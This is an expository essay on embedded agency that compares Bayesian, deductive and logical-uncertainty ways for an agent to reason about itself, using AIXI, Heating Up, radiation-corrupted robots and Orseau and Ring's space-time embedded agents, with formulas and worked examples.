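# Bayesian, Deductive and Logical-Uncertainty Approaches to Reasoning About Embedded Agents

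## What is an embedded agent, and which three ways of reasoning are compared?

An embedded agent is part of the environment it models and acts on. Every person is an embedded agent, and so is every program running on a physical computer. Most of the mathematics of rational choice describes an agent that stands outside its environment, sends actions in, receives observations back, and never has to reason about itself. The theory of embedded agency is about what happens to that mathematics when the agent is inside the environment, where it is smaller than the world it must understand and has to predict its own next decision.

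*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety), draws the contrast with two characters. The first, Alexei, plays a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so for him it is a function from button presses to pixels. He may be unsure which game he is playing, but he can hold every game it might be in his head, and he knows exactly which presses produce which pixels in each. He never has to think about himself, because the game does not contain him.

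Emmy lives in the world she acts on and has no fixed channels for input and output. If the world contains a second copy of her, running the same code on the same memories, it is unclear whether her decision controls one body or both. She is smaller than her world, so she cannot store one complete model of it, let alone a model of every way it might be. She can reason about herself and change herself, but she has to judge whether a change is an improvement. She is also made of the same kinds of parts as everything around her. Demski and Garrabrant warn against treating these four properties as separate problems. For instance, Emmy can improve herself because she is made of parts, and a world much larger than she is may well contain copies of her, which make it unclear what her inputs and outputs are.

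Choice is puzzling for Emmy. Alexei compares the outputs of his function for different inputs and picks the input with the best output. Emmy will take exactly one action, and which one she takes is a fact about her world, so it is hard to say what makes that action better than the ones she never takes.

### AIXI, the agent outside the world

Alexei has an exact mathematical counterpart in AIXI, an ideal agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes its simplest version in one line, which is easier to follow when split in two:

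$$W(x_{1:m} \mid a_{1:m}) = \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_{1:m})\,=\,x_{1:m}} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

$$\text{chosen action} = \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{x_k} \; \max_{a_{k+1}} \sum_{x_{k+1}} \cdots \; \max_{a_m} \sum_{x_m} \; R \cdot W(x_{1:m} \mid a_{1:m})$$

The agent's lifetime is $m$ cycles. In cycle $k$ the agent takes an action $a_k$, and the environment returns a percept $x_k$, which consists of an observation and a reward. The shorthand $a_{1:m}$ stands for all the actions from cycle 1 to cycle $m$, and $x_{1:m}$ for all the percepts.

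The first line gives a weight $W$ to each possible course of events. Each $q$ is a program that might be the environment, and $U$ is a universal machine, a computer that can run any program. The sum includes only the programs that, given the actions $a_{1:m}$, produce exactly the percepts $x_{1:m}$. AIXI learns by excluding programs that don't match what has already happened. Each remaining program adds $2^{-\ell(q)}$ to the weight, where $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits, so a 10-bit program counts eight times as much as a 13-bit one. In the second line, $R$ is the total reward from cycle $k$ until the end. To its left, each $\sum$ averages over the percepts that might arrive, using the weights $W$, and each $\max$ picks the best action in reply. They alternate because the agent will see each percept before it acts again. The $\arg\max$ at the front returns the first action of the best plan.

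The weights come from the Solomonoff prior. The prior probability of some data is the chance that a universal machine's output begins with that data when the machine runs a program written by coin flips. Any particular program of $n$ bits has probability $2^{-n}$, so simple worlds start with more weight than complicated ones, and every computable world starts with some weight.

No symbol in the formula stands for the agent as a thing in the world. The actions enter $U$ from outside, and the search for the best plan happens nowhere in the environment that $q$ describes. Demski and Garrabrant call such agents dualistic. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, spell out one consequence: AIXI treats its own policy as fixed, something that no event in the environment can overwrite. There is also a mismatch of power. The candidate environments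 are all computable and AIXI is not, so AIXI could not find itself among them. (Hutter does describe AIXI as "embedded" in an unknown environment, but he means that it interacts with one. The environment does not contain it.)

### Inside the world, or short of computing power

Emmy's smallness makes it easy to confuse being embedded with being bounded. An embedded agent is inside the world and made of the same material, while a bounded agent has limited computing power. Emmy is both, as is every real agent, and writers often conflate the two. The wiki entry *Embedded Agency* on the Alignment Forum, a site where researchers discuss AI alignment, also uses the term for a second problem, that of reasoning with limited computation, data and time. Demski and Garrabrant state that embedded agents are non-Bayesian, which is a fair claim about embedded agents that are also bounded but too strong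 for embedded agents in general.

An agent can meet either condition without the other. MC-AIXI-CTW, a working approximation of AIXI, is bounded but still dualistic. Hutter reports that it learned Pac-Man and tic-tac-toe without being given the rules. It runs on an ordinary computer, but its model of a game doesn't include that computer. Reflective AIXI is the opposite case. Both the agent and its candidate environments can consult a reflective oracle, which answers questions about programs that may themselves consult it. The agent therefore has no kind of computing power that its world lacks, and the world may contain other agents like it. Wyeth and Hutter consider this an excellent approach to embeddedness, but with the serious limitation that the agent remains computationally unbounded.

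In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) class reflective AIXI as a "decoupled" (dualistic) agent rather than an embedded one, because it has beliefs only about the environment that receives its actions. Their own Bayesian agents meet a stricter standard of embeddedness. They have beliefs about whole "universes", each of which generates both the agent's actions and its percepts. But the most general version weighs every computable universe, which no physical machine could do.

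Any agent that someone could actually build meets the second condition if it meets the first. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) proves this for environments that can simulate any algorithm and so can run the agent as part of their own dynamics. In such an environment, the agent's capacity cannot exceed the size of its internal state space, which is finite. The computer scientists Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring had built a similar limit into a 2012 framework in which, as *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) describes it, the environment computes the agent and sets its resources. Separating the two conditions still matters in theory, because one method may give an agent sound beliefs about itself only by assuming infinite computation, while another may run on real hardware but leave the agent confused about its own choices.

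### Three answers to one question

Emmy is an embedded agent, which means she is part of the world she is trying to predict. When she chooses whether to turn left or right, she has to reason about what her own program will output. Alexei doesn't have to do this because he is outside the world he acts on. The three broad approaches open to Emmy are Bayesian reasoning, deduction and logical uncertainty.

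A Bayesian spreads probability over possible worlds and revises it by Bayes' rule,

$$P(h \mid e) = \frac{P(e \mid h)\,P(h)}{P(e)}.$$

The new probability of a hypothesis $h$ is its old probability, multiplied by how strongly it predicted the evidence $e$ and divided by how strongly all the hypotheses together predicted it. To reason about itself, the agent includes itself in the possible worlds it considers. If it turns left nine times in ten in half of these worlds, by weight, and half the time in the rest, it expects to turn left with probability 0.7. When it does turn left, it learns about itself from that action. The first group's share rises to 0.45/0.70, about 64 percent, and its forecast of another left turn rises to about 76 percent. Meulemans and colleagues call an agent's forecast of its own actions its self-model.

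A Bayesian agent runs into a problem if it already knows its own source code. Standard probability theory assigns probability 1 to every logical truth, so it requires logical omniscience, meaning certainty about every logical consequence of one's beliefs. What a known program does with a known input is such a consequence. Demski and Garrabrant point out that a Bayesian agent that knows its source code should therefore already know its action. The theory cannot represent an agent that has read a program but has not yet worked out what it does.

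A deductive reasoner looks for a proof, which is a finite, machine-checkable chain of steps that derives a statement from axioms using fixed rules. A proof system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. In ordinary logic, an inconsistent system proves every statement, so its proofs are useless as a guide. The agent writes "this program outputs left" as a formal statement, using a standard technique called quining to refer to its own code, and searches for a proof. The example agent in *Embedded Agency* spends a fixed time looking for proofs of what it would gain from each action, then acts on the result. Such an agent needs no prior, but it has no guidance where it finds no proof, and Gödel's first incompleteness theorem shows that any consistent, sufficiently rich system with a checkable list of axioms can neither prove nor disprove some statements. The agent's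 action also depends on the very search it is reasoning about, which creates problems because of Löb's theorem, a result about what a system can conclude from its own proofs.

Hutter would not start from deduction, which is no part of AIXI's architecture. He treats all inference as tentative, and logic as the limiting case in which probabilities come extremely close to 0 or 1. He hopes AIXI would learn to reason logically wherever that earns reward, but says nobody has yet shown that it would.

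The third approach, logical uncertainty, gives the statement a probability before any proof exists. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) gives the example of betting on the 50th digit of π before calculating it. The digit follows from the definition of π, so experiments are irrelevant, but someone without time to calculate it can reasonably give each possible digit a probability of one in ten. An agent can reason the same way about its own program. It might give "left" a probability of 70 percent, perhaps because similar programs have mostly gone left, and then change that to 100 or 0 percent once it has a proof.

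That 70 percent may match the Bayesian's number, but it reflects a different kind of uncertainty. The Bayesian is unsure which world it is in. A logically uncertain agent could know its world completely, including the laws of physics and the starting conditions, and still be unsure what follows from them. Demski and Garrabrant picture probability as a set of scales with possible worlds as the weights, and logic as a tree that grows from its axioms. An observation removes weights from the scales. The logically uncertain reasoner has to place weights according to branches that have not grown yet, meaning consequences it has not yet worked out, and it is far from obvious what makes one placement better than another. The logical inductor, which Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, is based on one answer to that question, and Demski and Garrabrant call it an early attempt.

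### The four tests

Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone mapping the final route of a road that is still being built. The builders will read the map and deliberately build a different route, so no map can be accurate. An agent that predicts its own action may have the same problem, because the action depends on the prediction. If its rule is to do the opposite of whatever it expects, any confident forecast of its action will be wrong.

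Self-trust is an agent's trust in its own future reasoning. A driver plans the route to an unfamiliar city but not every turn of the wheel, and counts on her later self to manage the rest. Any agent that learns has to rely in this way on conclusions it has not reached yet. A logically omniscient agent does not have this problem, because it can work out in advance exactly what its later self will do in each circumstance. Other agents can't make that prediction, so they need other grounds for trusting their later selves.

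An action counterfactual is a claim about what would happen if the agent took a given action, including one it will not take. Alexei reads these claims off his function, but Emmy has no function. Once she has worked out that she will turn left, she knows that the premise "I turn right" is false. The usual formula for conditional probability then divides zero by zero. In ordinary logic, every conclusion follows from a false premise, so she cannot use proof alone to tell a sensible forecast from an absurd one.

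The last test is computability, which a method can fail to different degrees. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, names uncomputability as AIXI's major drawback. He later adds that AIXI's actions are at least limit-computable if its lifetime is fixed and finite, meaning that a program can approximate them by successive guesses that converge, with no known bound on how long that takes. Meulemans and colleagues note that AIXI with an infinite horizon is not even limit-computable, although a version that settles for nearly optimal actions is. Even a fully computable method may need more steps than any physical machine has time for, so a bounded agent also has to consider how much computation a method needs.

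## Should an agent be modelled as standing outside its environment?

Programmers and decision theorists routinely model an Emmy, who is part of her environment, as if she were an Alexei, who stands outside his. A chess program runs on a chip in the same world as its opponent, but the programmer leaves the chip out of the program's model of the game, and this doesn't make the program play worse. No real agent stands outside its environment, but modelling one that way may still be a good idealisation, like the frictionless plane in mechanics. Whether it is depends on what the separation provides and what goes wrong when it doesn't hold.

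### What the separation provides

Most optimisation methods choose as Alexei does, by searching for the action that scores highest under some function $f$, written $\arg\max_a f(a)$. "Best action" then has an exact meaning, because $f$ has a value even for actions the agent never takes. Demski and Garrabrant point out that this requires separating the agent from the world cleanly enough to treat outcomes as a function of actions. AIXI has such a function because it can run each candidate environment on any action, including those it doesn't go on to take. Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, asks what evaluating untaken actions would mean for a deterministic agent inside a deterministic world, which is Emmy's puzzle.

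The separation also makes theorems possible. Ray Solomonoff proved in 1978 that a predictor using his prior converges to the true probabilities for any computable source of data. For agents that act, Demski and Garrabrant cite a result about a variant of AIXI that randomises its actions somewhat, using Thompson sampling. This variant acts optimally in the long run in any environment that behaves like a program with access to random bits. The proof assumes realizability, which means that the true environment has positive prior probability.

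Such guarantees are hard to keep once the environment can depend on the agent's code. Orseau and Ring (2012) argue in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* that, for any agent, some environment gives that agent's code zero reward forever and gives every other agent full reward at every step. So no agent can do as well as all the others in every environment, even in the long run. An environment that receives only actions can't single out an agent this way, because it would give the same rewards to a different agent that sent the same actions.

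Another reason comes from how people state decision problems. In the five-and-ten problem, for instance, an agent chooses between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill. The theorist describes the situation first, supplies an agent afterwards, and can try another if that agent takes the five dollars. Demski and Garrabrant observe that anyone who can swap agents in this way has already divided the world into an agent and an environment with a gap where the agent goes, and that making this division is most of the difficulty. Without the gap, it is hard to say what it means for one agent to do better than another at the same problem.

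But this shows only that the theorist needs an outside view. The agent in the hole can't try out replacements for itself, and it never observes the function that connects its possible actions to their results. Demski and Garrabrant don't conclude from this that the right answer is whatever the agent makes up, because people do manage to take the ten dollars and so must be doing something that a theory could describe.

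### Does deciding rule out predicting?

AIXI assigns probabilities to its percepts but not to its own actions. Some philosophers, chiefly Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi, think that any agent should have this gap while it is deciding what to do. Their slogan is "deliberation crowds out prediction". Rabinowicz's *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* distinguishes a weak thesis, that an agent who is choosing doesn't give any of her options a probability of exactly 0 or 1, from a strong thesis, that she gives them no probabilities at all.

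The weak thesis has some appeal, since someone who is already certain that she will turn left seems to have nothing to decide. The strong thesis needs more argument. Spohn's argument for it, as Rabinowicz reconstructs it, has four premises.

1. A person's probability for an event is her betting rate for it. This is the price of a fair bet divided by the prize, where a fair bet is one she would as readily sell as buy. If she would buy or sell, for 90, a bet that pays 200, her probability is 0.45.
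2. She is certain that she will take the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by probability.
3. A bet on her own action changes what the action is worth. If she has bet that she will do A, then doing A also earns her the net gain, which is the prize minus the price.
4. She should therefore accept the bet if the value of A plus the net gain is greater than the value of her best alternative, and refuse it if it is smaller.

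It follows that the ratio of price to prize does not affect whether she accepts. Suppose turning left is worth 10 to her and turning right is worth 12. If she is offered a bet on "left" that costs 97 and pays 100, she accepts, because she can turn left, gain 3 from the bet and end up with 13. A bet that costs 1 and pays 2 would bring her only to 11, so she refuses it and turns right. She has accepted a rate of 0.97 and refused a rate of 0.5, which no one with a fixed probability for "left" would do. Spohn concludes that she has no betting rate for "left", and by the first premise she has no probability for it either.

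Rabinowicz accepts the link between probabilities and bets for the sake of argument, but notes that it may be looser than Spohn needs. People are normally ready to bet according to their probabilities, but their own actions seem a likely exception, because betting on an action changes the action, unlike betting on the weather. An agent may therefore have a probability for her action that her bets don't reveal, just as water has a temperature that a thermometer can't measure usefully if it heats the water. The second premise is also an odd one for this argument, because an agent who is certain she will take the best action, and has worked out which one that is, has already predicted her choice.

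Spohn and Levi also argue that probabilities for one's own options would be useless even if one could have them, because they could play no part in the choice. In a reply quoted in *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019), the decision theorist James Joyce grants that it is always a fallacy to reason "I am likely to do A, so I should do A". But he argues that a decision theory can avoid the fallacy without banning these probabilities, as long as it doesn't use an action's probability to calculate any action's expected utility. The agent can then believe that she will probably turn left without treating that as a reason to do so.

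Alan Hájek goes further in *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016). He rejects the arguments from agency, uselessness, betting and decision theory, and suggests several theoretical uses that probabilities for one's own options could have. His critics mostly don't defend Spohn's argument. In *Deliberation and Prediction* (2016), Katia Vavova agrees with Hájek's diagnosis of some of the bad arguments, but thinks he overlooks the most plausible version of the view he opposes and the best case for it. Liu and Price (2018), in a different paper with the same main title, consider much of the dispute terminological, or dependent on the model of an agent that each side has in mind.

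Levi's version also has a problem with time. He lets an agent assign probabilities to her future choices, but requires her to give them up when she comes to choose. Rabinowicz asks how she could do that. If she had good evidence on Monday that she would probably turn left on Tuesday, then on Tuesday she still has that evidence and remembers what she concluded from it. Rabinowicz suggests that a defender of the thesis could divide the mind into parts, so that the part that forms beliefs keeps the probability and the part that chooses doesn't consult it. This is a much weaker claim, which both Joyce and the designer of an embedded agent could accept.

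It is also hard to keep the gap open once an agent knows enough about how the world tracks her. A theory that evaluates actions by conditional probabilities seems at first to need a probability for each action, because the usual formula divides by it. Rabinowicz replies that the agent could have the conditional probabilities and leave the action's own probability blank. But the blank may fill itself in. Let $L$ be "she turns left" and $F$ be "her friend forecasts left". Suppose she thinks the forecast is "left" in 80 percent of the cases where she goes left and in 20 percent of the others. Suppose she also thinks she goes left in 80 percent of the cases where the forecast is "left" and in 20 percent of the others. Then

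$$P(F) = 0.8\,P(L) + 0.2\,(1 - P(L)), \qquad P(L) = 0.8\,P(F) + 0.2\,(1 - P(F)),$$

and the only solution is $P(L) = 0.5$. She has predicted her own action without meaning to. An agent that lives among good predictors of its behaviour will often be in this position.

Even if the strong thesis were true, it would not justify AIXI. Most defenders apply the thesis only to the choice at hand, and Rabinowicz notes that a player in a game with several moves may have to predict her own later choices. AIXI predicts neither its current choice nor its later ones. Its formula takes a $\max$ over every later action, which treats each future choice as if AIXI were making it now.

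### Heat, radiation and copies

An agent's physical existence can affect its results in ways that its list of actions leaves out. For example, thinking uses energy, takes time and gives off heat. Something might also alter the agent's memory or computing device, and Orseau and Ring warn that an agent that doesn't recognise this may tend toward very risky behaviour. There may also be a copy of the agent elsewhere in the world. In the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, two copies each decide whether to cooperate with the other, and neither can sensibly treat the other's choice as fixed.

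In Soares's Heating Up game, an agent faces a box that contains ten prizes and is designed to give one to each agent. Action P takes a single prize. Action X cracks the box open and takes all ten, but it requires the agent to reverse a hash, which means finding an input that produces a given scrambled output. This takes an enormous amount of computation. The box has a thermometer and destroys itself and all the prizes if it detects too much heat coming from the agent.

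| | Agent stays cool | Agent overheats |
|---|---|---|
| Action P | 1 | 0 |
| Action X | 10 | 0 |

The payoff depends on how the agent reaches its action as well as on the action itself. An agent that already had the answer in memory would get 10 for carrying out X, while an agent that carried out X after a long search would get nothing. Soares says that whether a clever agent could find the answer without getting too hot depends on the particular environment and hardware.

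Soares criticizes a measure of intelligence that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed in 2007. The measure adds up an agent's total rewards over all computable environments, giving simpler environments more weight. Each environment is a program that receives the agent's actions and returns percepts. It never receives the agent's temperature, so the sum doesn't include the Heating Up game, and an agent's score doesn't reflect how well it would play that game.

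In the comments on *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World Models* (2015), which Soares posted as So8res to announce the paper, a reader objected that the computer could have heat sensors. If their readings were part of the agent's observations, the agent could learn which actions lead to which readings. Soares granted that a high-scoring agent might do well if it had a channel for heat. But a high score is no reason to expect this, because the measure only covers performance where thinking carries no penalty. He doubted that AIXItl, a computable version of AIXI that limits the length and running time of the programs it considers, could do well at all, since it has no way to consider thinking less for a few steps.

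Ten years later, Wyeth (2025) defended the reader's position in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*. Wyeth argued that if an approximation of AIXI controls which computations run on its hardware, it will learn how those computations affect the world, including the heat they produce. If it doesn't control them, the game is somewhat unfair to it, but with experience of similar situations it will still learn to predict that it is about to overheat. Wyeth adds that the details depend on where one draws the boundary of the AIXI approximation. Wyeth seems right about what an agent could learn, but Soares's complaint about the measure still holds, because someone has to redraw that boundary for each such case and the Legg–Hutter measure contains no rule for doing so.

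Wyeth then proposes a version of the game that AIXI would fail. Suppose overheating disrupts the agent's hardware, so that it takes actions it did not intend. AIXI wouldn't learn to predict this, because it plans its decisions and never predicts them. Wyeth takes a simpler example from the mathematician Samuel Alexander. A robot cleans up a nuclear disaster site where some rooms have enough radiation to flip bits in its memory and make it misbehave. A naive AIXI would keep returning to those rooms, each time planning to behave properly.

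Experience doesn't help the robot. Suppose that work outside the room earns 5, while inside, cleaning earns 10 and knocking over a barrel earns 0. The radiation turns "clean" into "knock over" four times in five, so entering is worth $0.2 \times 10 + 0.8 \times 0 = 2$ on average, and the robot should stay out. But if its memory records the actions that its body performed, it learns, correctly, that cleaning earns 10 and knocking over a barrel earns 0. It then values entering at the maximum of the two, 10, and goes in. Each accident only confirms that knocking over a barrel earns 0, so the robot keeps going in.

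### Repairing AIXI without moving it inside

Wyeth and Hutter devised a repair that leaves AIXI outside its environment. Wyeth calls the interference action corruption, and models it as a function that may change the chosen action, depending on past and present actions and percepts. The repaired agent, hardened AIXI, recomputes at every step which actions it would have chosen in the past, and uses those in place of the ones its body performed. In the example, its history now shows that choosing to clean earned 0 four times in five. Choosing to clean in that room is therefore worth 2, and the robot stays out of the room. It never has to consider that its choices come from a machine, because it can treat the room as a place where choosing to clean usually doesn't work.

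Whether AIXI can learn about the radiation therefore depends on which side of the boundary the fault is on. Hardened AIXI puts the boundary between the choice and the body, so the fault is in the environment, where AIXI can study it. This requires the agent to reconstruct its own past choices. An ideal agent can do this exactly, but a bounded agent that has since become better at reasoning may reconstruct choices it never made, and then mistake its own earlier errors for interference.

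The alternative is to let the agent predict its own actions. Wyeth's self-reflective AIXI does this using a reflective oracle. It picks its current action by the reward it expects to follow, and treats its later actions as events to forecast. A robot of this kind that had learned how it behaves in the radioactive room would expect to knock over the barrel, so it would avoid the room. The two designs behave differently if the world always swaps two actions. Hardened AIXI learns to send the opposite of the action it wants, while self-reflective AIXI selects the action it wants. Wyeth considers this fairly reasonable, because a decision theory is supposed to tell an agent which action to want if it has control.

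Self-prediction also has a drawback, which Wyeth illustrates with an example called "Sink or swim". An agent that swims very well wants to get from one island to another, but once in the water it could choose to sink. AIXI jumps because it plans to swim afterwards. An agent that is unsure what it will do in the water may never jump, and so never find out that it would have swum. Planning through one's later choices, as AIXI does, amounts to complete self-trust, which is appropriate here but not in the radioactive room. Wyeth suspects that some such trade-off is unavoidable.

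An agent that takes its own malfunctions into account can reason badly about the actions it doesn't take. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that almost always takes the left path. It would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, in which case it would be insane and much else would go wrong. So it expects the right path to be terrible, and goes left. If this is its only reason for going left, it has made a mistake, because it has learned nothing about the path itself. AIXI can't make this mistake because it is modelled as standing outside its environment, so it can't represent radiation damaging its circuits.

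### The agent as bits on the world's tape

Orseau and Ring remove the boundary between agent and environment in two stages. In the first, space embedding, the agent's code and memory are in the environment. At each step the current program proposes its successor, which the environment may alter or replace before it runs. An outside machine with unlimited computing power still runs the agent. The second stage, space-time embedding, removes that machine, and the environment computes the agent as it computes everything else. One can picture the world as a Turing machine with several tapes, which holds the agent on one tape and reads and writes that tape like any other.

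They define the best agent as

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi_1 \in \Pi^{\tilde l}} V(\pi_1), \qquad V(\pi_{<t}) = \sum_{\pi_t} \rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{<t})\,\bigl[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t})\bigr].$$

Here $\pi_t$ is what the agent's tape holds at step $t$, and $\pi_{<t}$ is everything it held before. The term $\rho$ is the probability that the world turns those earlier contents into $\pi_t$. The function $u$ scores the history so far between 0 and 1, and $\gamma_t$ is the weight on step $t$. The set $\Pi^{\tilde l}$ contains every starting program of at most $\tilde l$ bits. AIXI's formula has a $\max$ at every step, but this one has a single $\arg\max$ over starting programs, after which the world determines what the tape holds.

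Their example uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple local rules. The agent starts as a square patch of cells containing a pattern called its "heart", and it scores 1 for every step at which the heart is intact. Gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid, may arrive from outside and destroy the heart. The best starting patch is the one whose heart survives longest on average. To survive, the agent may have to detect and dodge gliders, and the heart may move away from its original cells. After the first few steps, the boundary between agent and environment can become unclear or disappear.

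This framework can represent all four problems above. The world can rewrite the agent, flip its actions, contain copies of it and respond to its heat, because these are all things that happen to the tapes. This generality has two drawbacks.

Someone has to carry out the remaining $\arg\max$. Demski and Garrabrant object that the definition relies on a kind of superintelligent designer who thinks about reality from outside and selects an agent to put into it, a position that no embedded agent can occupy. Orseau and Ring come close to saying the same. They write that only the processes that fix the initial program, such as the programmers, exercise genuine choice, and add that the programmers are part of the environment too. They also say that their framework circumvents self-reference, because it simply scores every program and takes the best, which may or may not reason about itself. The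 equation therefore specifies which program a programmer should install, but not how Emmy should reason from inside her environment. The designer also needs $\rho$. Soares complains that $\rho$ must already contain our beliefs about the environment, so the definition gives little guidance on how to form them, and Orseau and Ring concede that we greatly lack insight into $\rho$.

Wyeth and Hutter worry instead that the model assumes too little to be a useful theory of intelligence, though they agree that it seems to capture every problem of embeddedness. AIXI's definition implies a good deal about how AIXI behaves, for example that it discards hypotheses that its percepts contradict. Defining an agent as the best patch of cells implies nothing comparable about its behaviour. In a part of the grid that no glider ever reaches, an inert block would score as well as anything could, and it would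 have no beliefs.

Agents that reason about themselves as part of their environment face further difficulties. MIRI's *New paper* (2014) announces work by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares on agents that see their future versions as an ordinary part of the environment. In one model based on formal logic, a naively designed agent of this kind can put off an important task forever.

### When the boundary can stay

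Reinforcement learning has traditionally treated the agent as separate from its environment. Some work from 2025 loosens this separation, though less than Orseau and Ring do. Examples are *The World Is Bigger!*, the "universes" of Meulemans and colleagues, and the joint AIXI that Wyeth and Hutter analyse, a variant of AIXI in which one set of beliefs covers both actions and percepts.

Wyeth asks how much the starting assumption matters if the agent can learn. He compares an agent that has separate beliefs about its policy and its environment with one that has a single set of beliefs about both. If all the programs involved can consult a reflective oracle, each agent's beliefs give any course of events at least some fixed fraction of the probability that the other's give it. The first agent can then approximately learn that it is embedded, and the second can learn that it isn't, so the outside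 view is an initial bias that evidence can remove. The result requires unlimited computation and concerns beliefs, not actions. Wyeth also tried to prove that a self-predicting agent with enough self-trust acts almost optimally, but he has since marked the proof as broken.

A practical test for an agent that treats itself as outside its environment is whether two agents that choose the same actions by different computations would always get the same results. The chess program passes this test because its opponent responds to its moves, and how it found them makes no difference as long as it keeps to its time limit. The outside view gives the right answers in this case, even though the program is as physical as the board.

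Heating Up fails the test, but a designer who knows about the thermometer can fix this by adding "think less" to the agent's actions and temperature to its percepts. Results then depend only on what the agent does and sees. Hardened AIXI is the same type of repair for radiation. Such repairs work when the physical effect shows up in the agent's percepts and the agent survives enough instances to learn from them. A robot destroyed by its first dose of radiation cannot learn from it, so its designer has to give it the relevant belief in advance.

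Copies and good predictors of the agent are harder to model. If another machine runs the agent's program, or reads it before deciding how to treat the agent, the result depends on the program itself. Two agents that make the same choice today may get different treatment because one of them would have chosen differently in some other situation. Adding more actions and percepts to the model doesn't remove that dependence. The agent needs some account of how its own reasoning appears elsewhere in the world, and a model that places the agent outside its environment can't include one.

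## What goes wrong when a Bayesian agent includes itself in its hypotheses?

A Bayesian agent can allow for copies and predictors of itself by including itself in its hypotheses, and Bayes' rule applies to such hypotheses unchanged. But the agent still has to calculate what each hypothesis predicts, and most theorems about Bayesian learning assume that one of the hypotheses is true. If the agent compares actions by conditional probability, every action must also have a positive probability. An embedded agent can fail to meet any one of these requirements even if it meets the others.

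### Storing oneself and running oneself

Whether an agent can contain a model of itself depends on what the model includes. Demski and Garrabrant write that an agent "can't fit inside its own head" because a model of the agent in every detail would have to be as big as the agent. But a program can contain its complete source code by quining, which uses one text both as an instruction and as data. An English version is: Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:". Anyone who obeys the instruction writes out the full text again.

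*A Swiss Pocket Knife for Computability* (2013) traces the technique to a theorem that Stephen Kleene published in 1938, whose proof essentially constructs a self-reproducing program. *Reflexive measurements, self-inspection and self-representation* (2016) uses the same theorem to show that a deterministic system capable of universal computation can contain a complete description of itself. But an agent can't also store a copy of everything in its memory at a given moment unless the contents can be compressed, because the copy would take up the whole memory.

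Even with its own source code, an agent has to run the code or reason about it to learn what it will do, and that takes time. Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, shows that no general shortcut exists. Suppose the deciders and the yes-or-no questions are numbered, and each decider gets a fixed number of steps to answer, with silence counting as no. If some method could predict any decider's answer to any question within the same number of steps, someone could build a contrary decider that, given question $k$, predicts decider $k$'s answer and gives the opposite. The contrary decider also finishes in time, so it has a number too. When it gets the question with that number, it has to give the opposite of the answer it gives, which is impossible. So any general method must sometimes take longer than the decider it predicts. Lloyd applies the same argument to a decider that answers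 questions about itself, and concludes that simulating oneself is less efficient than simply being oneself.

This still allows a lot of prediction. Lloyd recalls that he used to study the menu at a Santa Fe restaurant for a long time and then always order the same dish, as his wife knew he would. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) points out that the theorem behind such arguments rules out only a significantly faster simulation, so it doesn't stop one agent from predicting another that has slightly less computing power. An agent can also be 90 percent sure of its own next action because it has nearly always done the same thing before.

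Suppose one of a Bayesian agent's hypotheses contains an exact, step-by-step copy of the agent. To update on that hypothesis, the agent has to calculate exactly what it predicts, which means running the copy. But the copy is also calculating what the same hypothesis predicts. If the agent needs $t$ steps to decide, and spends $t$ of them on the simulation and at least one on anything else, then $t \geq t + 1$, which no finite number satisfies. An agent with unlimited computing power avoids this contradiction, but then, like AIXI, it does not appear in any of its own computable hypotheses. A bounded agent usually has to use a simplified model of itself, in which case none of its hypotheses is exactly true.

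### Learning when every hypothesis is false

Bayes' rule can never raise a probability from zero, so if the true world isn't among the agent's hypotheses, no amount of evidence will add it. A guarantee about log loss, a standard penalty for forecasts, still holds. A forecaster who gave probability $p$ to what happened loses $\log_2(1/p)$ bits. The loss is 0 bits for a probability of 1, 1 bit for one half, and 3 bits for one eighth.

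Let $w_h$ be the prior probability of hypothesis $h$, and $h(e)$ the probability that $h$ gives to all the evidence $e$ so far. The agent's own forecast is the mixture $\xi$, the average of its hypotheses weighted by their priors. None of the terms in the average is negative, so the whole is at least as large as any one of them:

$$\xi(e) = \sum_{h'} w_{h'}\,h'(e) \;\geq\; w_h\,h(e).$$

*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls this property dominance. Taking logarithms and reversing the sign, as *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) does, turns it into a bound on loss:

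$$\log_2\frac{1}{\xi(e)} \;\leq\; \log_2\frac{1}{h(e)} + \log_2\frac{1}{w_h}.$$

A hypothesis with a prior of 1/1024 can therefore beat the mixture by at most 10 bits in total, however many forecasts the agent makes. Over 10,000 forecasts, that is an average of at most a thousandth of a bit per forecast. This limit holds whether or not $h$ is true. Demski and Garrabrant suggest treating the hypotheses as experts whom the agent trusts to different degrees. The agent's trust in an expert is the expert's posterior probability, $w_h h(e)/\xi(e)$, which doubles whenever the expert gains one bit on the mixture. Starting from 1/1024, it can double ten times before it reaches 1, after which the mixture's forecasts are the same as that expert's.

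With the Solomonoff prior, the experts include every computable predictor, and a predictor written as an $n$-bit program can outperform the mixture by at most about $n$ bits. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that AIXI has to assume only that every predictor worth competing with is computable, not that the world is.

If the world is computable, Solomonoff's convergence theorem applies, and *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that the convergence is fast. If an $n$-bit program generates the whole sequence without randomness, the predictor makes at most about $1.4n$ errors in total.

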